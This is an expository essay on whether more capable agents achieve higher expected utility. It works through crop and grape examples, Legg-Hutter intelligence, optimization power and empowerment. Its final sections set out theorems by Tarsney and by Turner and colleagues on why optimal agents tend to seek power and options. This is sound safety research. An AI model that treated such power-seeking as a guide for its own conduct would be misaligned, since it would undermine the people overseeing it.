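# Whether more capable agents achieve higher expected utility

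## Set up the decision model and the comparison

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and much of philosophy. It ranks the options open to an agent (a person, a firm or a machine that chooses) by their expected utility, which is the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. A common premise is that a more capable agent, meaning one with more options, information, computation or measured performance, achieves higher expected utility. People rely on this premise when they pay for a forecast, hire an expert or predict how well an advanced AI system would achieve its goals. The premise is provable in some decision models and false in others, so anyone who asserts it needs to specify the model first.

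### States, acts and policies

A farmer must choose one of three crops before the growing season. She considers a wet season and a dry season equally likely.

| | Wet (probability 1/2) | Dry (probability 1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Crop B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Crop C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two seasons are the states of the world, which are complete descriptions of whatever the agent is uncertain about. The crops are her acts. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so planting crop A is the pair "10 if wet, 0 if dry". The probabilities she gives the states before she observes anything are her prior, and her utility function assigns a number to each consequence.

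Suppose she also hears a forecast before she plants. She then chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act, or a lottery over acts, to each observation she may make. With three crops and two possible forecasts, there are nine policies without lotteries, such as planting A after a wet forecast and C after a dry one. Her policy set contains the policies she can carry out, so it shrinks if she has no forecast or no seed for crop B.

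Longer plans fit the same format. Savage treated the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. In his example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. Savage counted "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" as one act.

Write $P(s,o)$ for the probability that the state is $s$ and the observation is $o$, and $u(a,s)$ for the utility of act $a$ in state $s$. The expected utility of a policy $\pi$, and the value of an agent with policy set $\Pi$, are

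$$U(\pi)=\sum_{s}\sum_{o}P(s,o)\,u(\pi(o),s), \qquad V(\Pi)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}U(\pi).$$

If $\pi(o)$ is a lottery, $u(\pi(o),s)$ stands for the average utility of the acts in it. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses this sum for the special case where the agent observes the state itself. The farmer without a forecast has nothing to condition on, so a policy is just a crop, and her value is 6.

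She gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between crops. Planting A or C with equal probability gives 5.5, the average of their expected utilities, 5 and 6. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the general point that expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some policy without randomness always reaches the maximum.

The formula applies only if a best policy exists and the sum has a definite value. The crop problem meets both conditions, but other problems may not. A best policy always exists when the policy set is finite, but Savage imagined someone who could choose any income below $100,000 a year, and who could therefore always have chosen a better one. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves that, for an agent interacting with an unknown computable environment and under some further assumptions, an unbounded utility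 function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

The acts also must not change the probabilities of the states. Planting a crop meets this condition when the states are types of weather. Smoking violates it when the states are life spans, because smoking changes how long a person is likely to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the smoking case to show that the states in Savage's model should instead describe how the smoker's body reacts to tobacco, which her choice does not change.

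$V(\Pi)$ is also the value of an agent that finds the best policy in its set. An agent that settles on another policy $\pi$ gets $U(\pi)$, which is at most $V(\Pi)$. Savage conceded that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess by surveying every possible policy, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists unbounded computation as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

### What the representation theorems license

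The payoffs in the table are utilities, not tonnes of grain or sums of money. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such numbers a precise meaning based on preferences between lotteries. We set the utility of the failed harvest at 0 and that of the best harvest at 10. Crop C's harvest has utility 6 if the farmer is indifferent between having it for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best harvest and a 40% chance of the failed one. She would then prefer crop C to crop A, because A offers only a 50% chance of the best harvest, which is a worse lottery than the one she finds as good as C.

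Their theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers exist for all outcomes together. There are four:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she finds Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then she finds Z at least as good as X.
- Continuity: for any outcome between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
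- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences, while Savage derived both from preferences. If a person would rather bet on rain than on drought for the same prize, Savage inferred that she thinks rain is more probable. He showed that preferences that obey his axioms determine exactly one probability function over the states, together with a utility function.

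For an agent who meets the axioms, saying that a policy has higher expected utility is therefore another way of saying that the agent prefers it. The theorems justify using the value formula only in this fairly narrow sense. Neither theorem mentions capability. Savage's probabilities are the ones that fit the agent's bets, and they may be badly wrong. The theorems also don't show that the agent performs any calculation. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for assessing choices, not a procedure for making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a sharper objection from several philosophers, that the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent's beliefs violate the laws of probability and she does not maximize expected utility. The theorem alone therefore can't show that she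 has coherent beliefs and maximizes expected utility. This objection doesn't undermine a comparison of capability levels, which uses only the preference ranking.

Expected utility is harder to apply to an agent who breaks the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem to challenge the theory. Savage reported that he at first preferred a certain $500,000 to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. No utility function yields both preferences. Savage concluded that he had made an error and reversed the second. Many people keep both and see nothing irrational in them, so higher expected utility does not track what they prefer.

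Whether real agents come close to satisfying the axioms is an empirical question. *Math for AI safety* gives two reasons to expect that some do. Competition may favour agents that behave like maximizers, and reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Neither reason guarantees that anyone else values what such an agent maximizes.

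### One utility function for both agents

Preferences determine the utility function except for its unit and zero point. If we multiply every payoff in the crop table by 10 and add 100, the expected utilities of A, B and C become 150, 140 and 160. The order is the same, and C's lead over A still equals A's lead over B. But C's expected utility was 20% above A's before the change and is about 7% above it after, so a percentage gain in expected utility means nothing by itself.

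Other changes to the utilities can change which crop is best. If only the utility of the best harvest rose from 10 to 20, the outcomes would keep their order from worst to best, but crop A would now have expected utility 10 and beat C. The comparison therefore needs utilities that represent the agent's preferences between lotteries as well as its ranking of outcomes.

The free choice of unit and zero matters more when two agents want different things. Suppose the farmer has a neighbour who wants the land left to wild birds, and whose best policy has an expected utility of 60 on his own scale. This doesn't show that he does better than she does, let alone ten times as well, because changing his unit can turn the 60 into 0.6 without changing his preferences. The *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even two people with identical preferences over everything,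 including lotteries, may differ in how much the outcomes matter to them: one may find some of the options superb and others torture, while the other may find none of them especially good.

The premise must hold the utility function fixed and vary only capability, comparing $V(\Pi_1)$ with $V(\Pi_2)$, both computed with the same $u$. If the agents have different utility functions, it means nothing definite to say that the more capable agent gets more of what it wants than the less capable agent does, unless we add a way to compare the two utility scales.

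The common utility function can differ from the agent's own. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which concerns designing programs for machines with limited speed and memory, uses a utility function external to the agent that defines the problem the designer wants solved. An agent's value is its expected utility under a probability distribution over environments. A comparison can come out differently under the designer's utility function than under the agent's, so an author should state which one is in use.

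### What the claim has to specify

Expected utility also depends on whose probabilities are used. Let $p$ be the probability of a wet season. Crop A then has expected utility $10p$, crop B has $8(1-p)$ and crop C has 6, so B is best when $p$ is below 1/4, A when it is above 3/5, and C in between. A farmer who assigns a wet season probability 0.7 plants A and expects 7. Her neighbour has the same options but assigns it 0.5, so he plants C and expects 6. If the neighbour is the evaluator, the person whose probabilities enter the calculation, planting A is worth 5 and planting C is worth 6. If the farmer is the evaluator, A is worth 7 and C is still worth 6. Each has made the best choice by their own prior, so a claim that one of them does better is incomplete unless it specifies the evaluator. If the evaluator thinks an agent's beliefs are wrong, making the agent better at acting on them may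 well lower the expected utility the evaluator calculates.

Expected utility also depends on whether it is calculated before or after the agent receives information, as an example from Savage shows. A shopper thinks that some grapes are poor, fair or excellent with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and may buy up to three pounds. Without further information, the best choice is to buy one pound, which has expected utility 1. If the shopper first tastes a few grapes and forms one of five impressions, there are 1,024 policies for choosing how much to buy after each impression. The best policy has expected utility 161/128, or about 1.26, calculated before the tasting. But the worst impression has probability 21/128, and after it the best choice is to buy nothing, which has expected utility 0.

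The information helped the shopper despite the drop from 1 to 0, because given that impression, the pound they would otherwise have bought has an expected utility of −1/3. A sound comparison puts both shoppers at the same stage and uses the same probabilities for both. The informed shopper then has 1.26 against the uninformed shopper's 1 before the tasting, or 0 against −1/3 after it. Comparing the informed shopper's 0 after tasting with the uninformed shopper's 1 before tasting mixes the two stages.

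An author must also choose between claiming "never lower" and "strictly higher", which need different support. Savage wrote that the value of a decision with a free observation "cannot be less, and typically is greater" than its value without one. A "never lower" claim covers every problem in some class, so a single counterexample refutes it, while a "strictly higher" claim depends on facts about the case at hand. For example, if a farmer who already has crops A and C is also offered B, her value stays at 6 when a wet season has even odds. If she gave a wet season only a 0.2 chance, B would raise her value from 6 to 6.4.

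None of these claims, even the strict one, guarantees a better outcome. Crop C has the highest expected utility, but A beats it in every wet season and B in every dry one. If a bunch of grapes is excellent, a shopper who tastes it still has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the worst impression. That shopper buys nothing and ends with utility 0, while someone who bought a pound untasted ends with 3. The safer crop also gets no extra value for being safe, because the utilities already include any dislike of risk. An expected-utility maximizer is therefore indifferent between two acts with equal expected utility, however widely their results vary.

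The option with higher expected utility is more likely to come out ahead when the choice is repeated many times. In a single season, a farmer who plants A has a better harvest than one who plants C half the time. If each sticks with the same crop, the chance that A gives the larger total falls to about 17% over ten seasons and below 2% over a hundred. These figures assume that utilities add up across years and that one season's weather doesn't help predict the next. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many decisions, such as whom to marry or which career to enter, come up only a few times in a life.

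## Say in what respect one agent is more capable

In the premise, only capability varies, while the utility function and the evaluator stay fixed, so whether the premise is true depends on what capability means. One farmer may be more capable than another because she has seed for more crops, a better forecast or a computer that can compare more planting plans. We can check whether she has these means without knowing anything about her harvests. Whether they raise her expected utility is a further question that takes a theorem to answer, and the theorems about options, information and computation each have their own conditions.

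Other definitions of capability are based on performance, so the more capable farmer is the one whose choices have higher expected utility. The premise is then true by definition for the fields on which we measured her. The separate claim that she would also do better on other soil needs an argument that the two soils are alike in the ways that affect her results.

### A weighted sum over environments

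The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very general performance measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

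$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favor agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

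They worked out how some simple agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that records which actions paid off after each observation scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that it can use. It also outranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels at chess but can do nothing else, because chess contributes only a tiny part of the sum. Planning raises the score too. On a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

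AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It gives each environment the prior weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, updates these weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its top score is expected, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations for AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that a policy has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence exactly when it maximizes expected reward under the same prior. In effect, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the expected utility $U(\pi)$ with environments as the states, $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as the prior and total reward as the utility. An evaluator who accepts that prior and utility function therefore learns nothing new from the statement that more intelligent agents achieve higher expected utility.

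Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the score as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter had suggested running agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time.

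### The share of policies that do at least as well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, proposed a different measure in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. We take all the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and calculate their share of all possible outcomes. The smaller the share, the smaller the target the agent has hit. Yudkowsky noted that the same idea applies to plans if we know their expected utilities. With a weighting $w$ that assigns every set of policies its share of the total, a policy's optimization power in bits is

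$$\mathrm{OP}(\pi)=-\log_2 w\big(\{\pi' : U(\pi')\ge U(\pi)\}\big).$$

The shopper who tasted grapes had 1,024 policies. If they all have equal weight, the best one scores 10 bits, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

The farmer's case shows how bits relate to utility. Suppose she hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of season. Her four best policies, out of nine, are these:

| Policy | Expected utility | Policies at least as good | Bits |
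|---|---|---|---|
| A after a wet forecast, B after a dry one | 7.2 | 1 of 9 | 3.17 |
| A after a wet forecast, C after a dry one | 7.0 | 2 of 9 | 2.17 |
| C after a wet forecast, B after a dry one | 6.2 | 3 of 9 | 1.58 |
| C after either forecast | 6.0 | 4 of 9 | 1.17 |

The first policy beats the second by one bit and 0.2 units of utility, and the second beats the fourth by one bit and one unit of utility. The policies rank in the same order by bits as by expected utility, but we can't work out the difference in utility between two policies from their difference in bits.

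The score also depends on which policies we count. If the farmer could also sow a weed with utility 0 in both seasons, she would have sixteen policies and her best one would score 4 bits, though her harvest would be no better. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a similar objection, that the measure seems to reflect mostly the size of the problem. Another reader asked how it differs from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in an arbitrary domain. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, explicitly starts from an assumed default distribution over outcomes, such as the one we'd expect if the agent did nothing.

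The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy later defined a version for policies that takes account of how complicated the goal is. Let $C$ stand for complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ bits if there is some utility function $U$ and prior $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well satisfies

$$C(\pi')\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

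The first term on the right measures how far the prior departs from a reference prior $\zeta_0$. If we fix the utility function and the prior, and give each policy the weight $2^{-C}$, we essentially get Yudkowsky's measure back. The extra terms prevent us from crediting an arbitrary policy with a goal made to fit it. Any policy perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does, but a description of this goal is about as long as the policy, so hardly any bits remain for $g$.

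### The share of attainable utility

A third measure compares what an agent gets with the best and worst it could have got. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) use it in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, which studies games where people delegate their choices to machines. They considered defining capability by the number of strategies an agent has, or by its time and memory. They decided against counting strategies because having fewer can help, for example when a player rules out an option in advance to avoid temptation or to make an opponent back down. They decided against time and memory because they wanted a measure that assumes nothing about an agent's computing resources.

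Their measure takes the other players' strategies as given. Let $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest expected utility the agent could get against those strategies. A strategy is an $\epsilon$-best response if its expected utility is at least

$$u_{\min}+(1-\epsilon)(u_{\max}-u_{\min}).$$

The agent's individual capability is 1 minus the smallest $\epsilon$ for which this holds, where $\epsilon$ is the share of the gap between the worst and best expected utilities that the agent fails to gain. Without a forecast, the farmer's crops A, B and C have expected utilities of 5, 4 and 6. Her capability is 1/2 if she plants A, 0 if she plants B and 1 if she plants C.

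The unit and zero point of the utility function cancel out, so we can apply this measure to agents who want different things. The farmer and her bird-loving neighbour each have capability 1 if each makes the best choice by their own standard. But capability measures how well an agent chooses, not how much utility it gets. A farmer who has only crops A and B, and plants A, has capability 1 and expected utility 5. Suppose another farmer also has crop C and an irrigated crop with expected utility 12. If he plants C, his capability is only 1/4, but his expected utility is 6. Higher capability guarantees higher expected utility only if the two agents have the same utility function and options and face the same strategies from others, in which case it does so by definition.

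### What an average leaves open

Any measure that combines several tasks into one number raises a further problem. Take two agents that each attempt two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, X has the higher average, but anyone who needs task 2 done should choose Y. If task 1 has a weight below 3/8, Y also has the higher average. Changing the unit can also put Y ahead. If we divide all task 1 scores by three, X averages 2 and Y about 2.7 with equal weights. Legg and Hutter put their environments on a common scale by limiting the total reward in each one to 1, but this limit is also a choice about how much each environment counts.

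*Universal Intelligence* describes a single task on which an agent that is more capable on average can do worse. A questioner repeatedly offers a player a $10 note and hands it over if the player says yes. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time. In round 13, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they fail in a particular case.

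If we weighted all possible problems equally, no agent would do better than another on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 for agents that search a finite set of points, inspecting one at a time without repeats, and are judged only by the values they find. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, all such agents perform equally well when their results are averaged equally over every way of assigning values to the points.

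Suppose, for example, that an agent may open two of three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, opening the first box gives no information about the others, so the agent finds one prize on average whatever rule it uses to choose the second. Suppose instead that boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents. An agent that opens box 1, then box 2 if it found a prize and box 3 if it didn't, finds 1.25 prizes on average. An agent that follows the opposite rule finds 0.75.

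Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. They conceded that a more general theorem of this kind might exist for computable agents, but knew of none. This is a good reply, since nobody thinks the environments people deal with are a uniform sample of all possible ones. Seasons, markets and chess openings all have regularities that an agent can learn from. But if a ranking is possible only because the weights are unequal, its quality depends on how well the weights are chosen.

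### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The weights in the Legg-Hutter formula depend on the reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program (a universal Turing machine). *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, treats this as harmless and picks one machine, because changing the machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all environments. But complexity appears in the exponent of the weights, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

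Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking. The version of AIXI that is best under one machine takes some first action. In one possible environment, that action leads to reward 0 forever, and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. A different reference machine can give this environment almost all of the weight, say $1-\epsilon$. Under the new measure, this version of AIXI scores at most $\epsilon$, while every policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\epsilon$.

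They also showed that any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. The proof gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no reward after the first departure from it. An agent that maximizes expected reward under these weights will therefore follow the policy, unless the expected reward from following it is almost zero.

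The ranking of agents across all computable environments depends entirely on the weights we give those environments. Without weights, we could call one agent better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is better than any other in this sense. Whenever two policies act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second one's.

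Leike and Hutter called the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a test is hard to take seriously if an agent that does nothing scores highest. But they knew of no natural machine to use instead. One attempt to find one started from how easily universal machines can simulate each other, and it failed because the probability distribution it sought does not exist. Requiring a machine to have a short translation program to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. The best reply is probably that real environments do not punish every agent that acts, which is also the reply that works against the no-free-lunch theorem. That is a claim about the world, though, and the formula provides no evidence for it. Someone who relies on an average score should say which tasks the agent will face, and how often.

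### Influence without a goal

All the measures so far need a utility function or at least a ranking of outcomes, but empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, does not. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to future states, so it measures how much difference the agent can make. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events that the agent can bring about, so an agent that can bring about eight has an empowerment of 3 bits.

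*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an agent can have a large influence on events and still be unable to achieve its goal. In its example, a person pursues one of four goals over three steps while a robot controls what the person's actions do. The robot can block all four goals and leave the person a board with seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none. This gives $8\times 8\times 8=512$ possible sequences of events, so the person's empowerment is 9 bits. But the switches don't affect any of the goals, so the person's capability for each goal (the probability of reaching it when trying to) is 0.

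The robot can also disable the switches and let the person reach the goals. Only 13 courses of events are then possible, because the person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or none. The person's empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits, but their capability for every goal is now 1. A robot designed to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches, and adding switches or steps increases the difference in empowerment between the two options without limit.

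Influence is still necessary for reaching goals. A person who can reach any one of four mutually exclusive goals must be able to bring about at least four different courses of events, which takes 2 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind. They also found, in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, that goals tended to be easier to reach from states with higher empowerment. The rank correlation within an environment averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order. But every possible outcome was a goal in these environments, so the correlation gives little support to a claim about an agent whose goals concern only a few of the things it can affect.

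### Choose a definition and avoid a circular argument

The main advantage of defining capability by means is that an observer can check the means before the agent acts, so we learn something new from a theorem that links them to expected utility. Empowerment has this advantage too, and it suits cases where the agent's goals are unknown, but it needs the extra assumption that the agent can influence the outcomes it cares about.

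Among the performance measures, the Legg-Hutter formula suits claims about general ability because it covers any agent and any computable task. Optimization power requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it is useful when the agent's utility function isn't fully known. Individual capability measures the quality of an agent's choices separately from the quality of its options, so a poor farmer who makes the best possible use of bad land gets the maximum score.

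An argument is circular if its only evidence that an agent is more capable is the success it is meant to predict. One test is whether anything would count as a more capable agent achieving lower expected utility. If any failure would be taken to show that the agent wasn't so capable after all, the premise is a definition and rules nothing out. Such a definition is legitimate, and *Universal Intelligence* openly says that an agent with a very high score operates successfully in a wide range of environments "by definition". The mistake is to use the definition to predict success on a task outside the measurement. Someone might argue, for example, that the system with the highest average test score is the most capable, that more capable agents get more of what they want, and that this system will therefore win a particular negotiation. The second step is true by definition only for the tests.

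In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described a way to predict success without this mistake. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer what an agent wants and how powerful it is, then predicts outcomes outside that evidence. Someone who has watched a chess player win fifty games can predict that she will win the next one, without being able to predict her moves. The prediction is testable because she may lose. It depends on the assumption that her next opponent is not much stronger than the previous fifty.

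## Compare agents that differ in their options

Options are the easiest kind of capability to compare, because one agent's policy set may contain the other's. A short proof then shows that the agent with more policies can achieve at least as high an expected utility. If neither set contains the other, we can make only a weaker claim, which depends on assumptions about what the agents want.

### Why a larger set can't have a lower value

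Suppose one agent has policy set $\Pi_1$, another has $\Pi_2$, and every policy in $\Pi_1$ is also in $\Pi_2$. Let $\pi^*$ be a best policy in $\Pi_1$. The second agent can carry out $\pi^*$ too, so the best policy in its set has at least the same expected utility:

$$V(\Pi_2)\ \ge\ U(\pi^*)\ =\ V(\Pi_1).$$

The gain is strict exactly when some new policy has higher expected utility than $\pi^*$. Suppose a farmer who can plant crop A or B chooses A, which has an expected value of 5. Adding seed for crop C raises her expected value to 6. Adding seed for crop D instead, which is worth 3 in every season, leaves it at 5. Crop D beats A in a dry season and B in a wet one, but she has to plant before she knows the season. D wouldn't help her whatever probability she gave to a wet season, because the better of A and B would still have an expected value of at least 40/9, or about 4.4.

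How much an option adds also depends on what else the agent can do. Adding crop C to A and B raises the farmer's expected utility by 1 if she doesn't have the 80% accurate forecast. It adds nothing if she does, because her best policy then never uses C.

The theorem applies only when one agent's options include all of the other's, so having more options isn't enough. For example, a farmer who can plant crops A, B or D has a value of 5, while a farmer who can plant only crop C has a value of 6. The theorem doesn't cover this pair because the first farmer can't plant C.

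### What the proof assumes

The proof needs the old best policy to stay available at its old expected utility, and it needs the agent to find the best policy in the larger set. In practice this comes to five assumptions:

- The old options remain. Suppose the farmer joins a cooperative that gives her seed for D but bars her from growing C. She goes from A, B and C to A, B and D, and her value falls from 6 to 5.
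- Having and choosing among options is free. If storing seed for D costs 0.2 whether or not she plants it, a farmer with A and B drops from 5 to 4.8. Comparing a long list of options takes time and effort too.
- The agent picks the best option. A farmer who has only C plants it and gets 6. If she then acquires seed for A and overestimates the chance of a wet season, she may switch to A, which is worth only 5.
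- The utility function does not penalize having options. Suppose the farmer would so regret passing up A in a wet season that C's harvest would then be worth 3 to her instead of 6. If she has only C, she gets 6. If she has both, C is worth 4.5 and A is worth 5.
- Nobody reacts to the larger set. If a landlord learns that the farmer can now grow C as well as A and B, and raises her rent by 2, she ends up with 4 where she used to get 5.

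We could count the regret, the storage cost and the rent as part of the outcomes. Planting C with seed for A in the barn would then be a different policy from planting C with an empty barn. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply, because the farmer with more seed could no longer carry out the other farmer's policy.

### Nested options and unknown goals

The theorem holds for every utility function, so we can use it without knowing what an agent wants. But whether the gain is strict depends on the utility function. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) worked out what we can say about this when we don't know the agent's goals.

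In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow from a given position produces a lottery over outcomes. He compares positions by the sets of lotteries they offer and asks which of two positions an agent would choose. This amounts to comparing two agents, one starting from each position.

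He represents ignorance about goals with a random agent, which maximizes expected utility and whose utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, meaning that exchanging the utilities of different outcomes never changes the probability. It doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions, and it gives probability zero to indifference among all outcomes. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

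Tarsney proved that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. Some utility functions rank the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set, and an agent with any other utility function is at worst indifferent. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position that offers the larger set.

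Suppose there are three outcomes. From one position, an agent can give any outcome it likes a 60% chance, which leaves 20% for each of the others. From a second position, it can give its favourite an 80% chance and leave 10% for each of the others. If the outcomes have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, the positions have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.85, so the agent would accept up to about a 17.6% risk of the worst outcome to move from the first position to the second. Whatever the utilities, the second position has higher expected utility unless the agent is indifferent among all three outcomes.

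The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, warns that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without sacrificing anything, then it is a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney's definition avoids this circular argument from performance to performance, because whether one set of lotteries contains another doesn't depend on what the agent wants. A more serious limitation, which he concedes, is that real options are rarely if ever nested, because most acts close off some possibilities that other acts leave open.

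### Sets that are not nested

Suppose one branch leads to outcome 1, and another lets the agent choose among outcomes 2, 3 and 4. Neither branch contains the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that likes outcome 1 best does better on the branch with a single outcome. But if we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the smaller branch, the larger branch contains it. Tarsney proved that whenever one branch contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the containing branch as the other.

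A symmetric distribution treats all outcomes alike, so a set of lotteries is exactly as likely to have a higher best expected utility than its relabelled copy as a lower one. Adding the remaining lotteries to the copy can't lower its best expected utility, for the same reason as in the theorem for nested sets. The larger branch is therefore at least as likely as the smaller one to have the higher best expected utility.

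We can calculate an exact probability if we also assume that the four utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The agent takes the larger branch when the best outcome is 2, 3 or 4, which happens with probability 3/4. With $n$ outcomes on one branch and $m$ on the other, the agent chooses the first with probability $n/(n+m)$. Any symmetric joint distribution without ties gives the same answer, even if the utilities aren't independent.

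If the utility of each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three options has an expected utility of 3/4, and a single option has 1/2. The branch with three options is then worth 1/4 more on average, but it is worth less for a quarter of the agents.

The relabelling result is much weaker than the one for nested sets, which holds for every utility function. It guarantees only that a utility function drawn from a symmetric distribution is at least as likely to favour the larger branch as the smaller one. Someone who knows the agent's utility function doesn't need this result, because they can compare the values of the two branches directly.

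"At least as likely" can't always be strengthened to "more likely". In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to a single lottery, while going down offers a choice between two:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery and one more lottery. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2, and a random agent goes down half the time. Tarsney recovered the "more likely" result with a stricter condition, which requires the larger set to extend beyond the relabelled copy in every direction.

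### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced the relabelling approach in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle a dispute over whether intelligent machines would seek power whatever their goals, or whether people who expect this are projecting human instincts onto them. They model the environment as a finite Markov decision process, which has a fixed list of states and in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's act. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy maximizes total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

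Turner and colleagues' theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function by reassigning its rewards among the states. The first of two acts "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments make the first act optimal and not the second as do the reverse. They proved that this holds when the first act's possible futures include a relabelled copy of the second's, provided that the agent can reach those futures only by taking one of the two acts immediately. Under the same conditions, they proved that for every probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many reassignments make the first act more likely to be optimal than the second as do the reverse.

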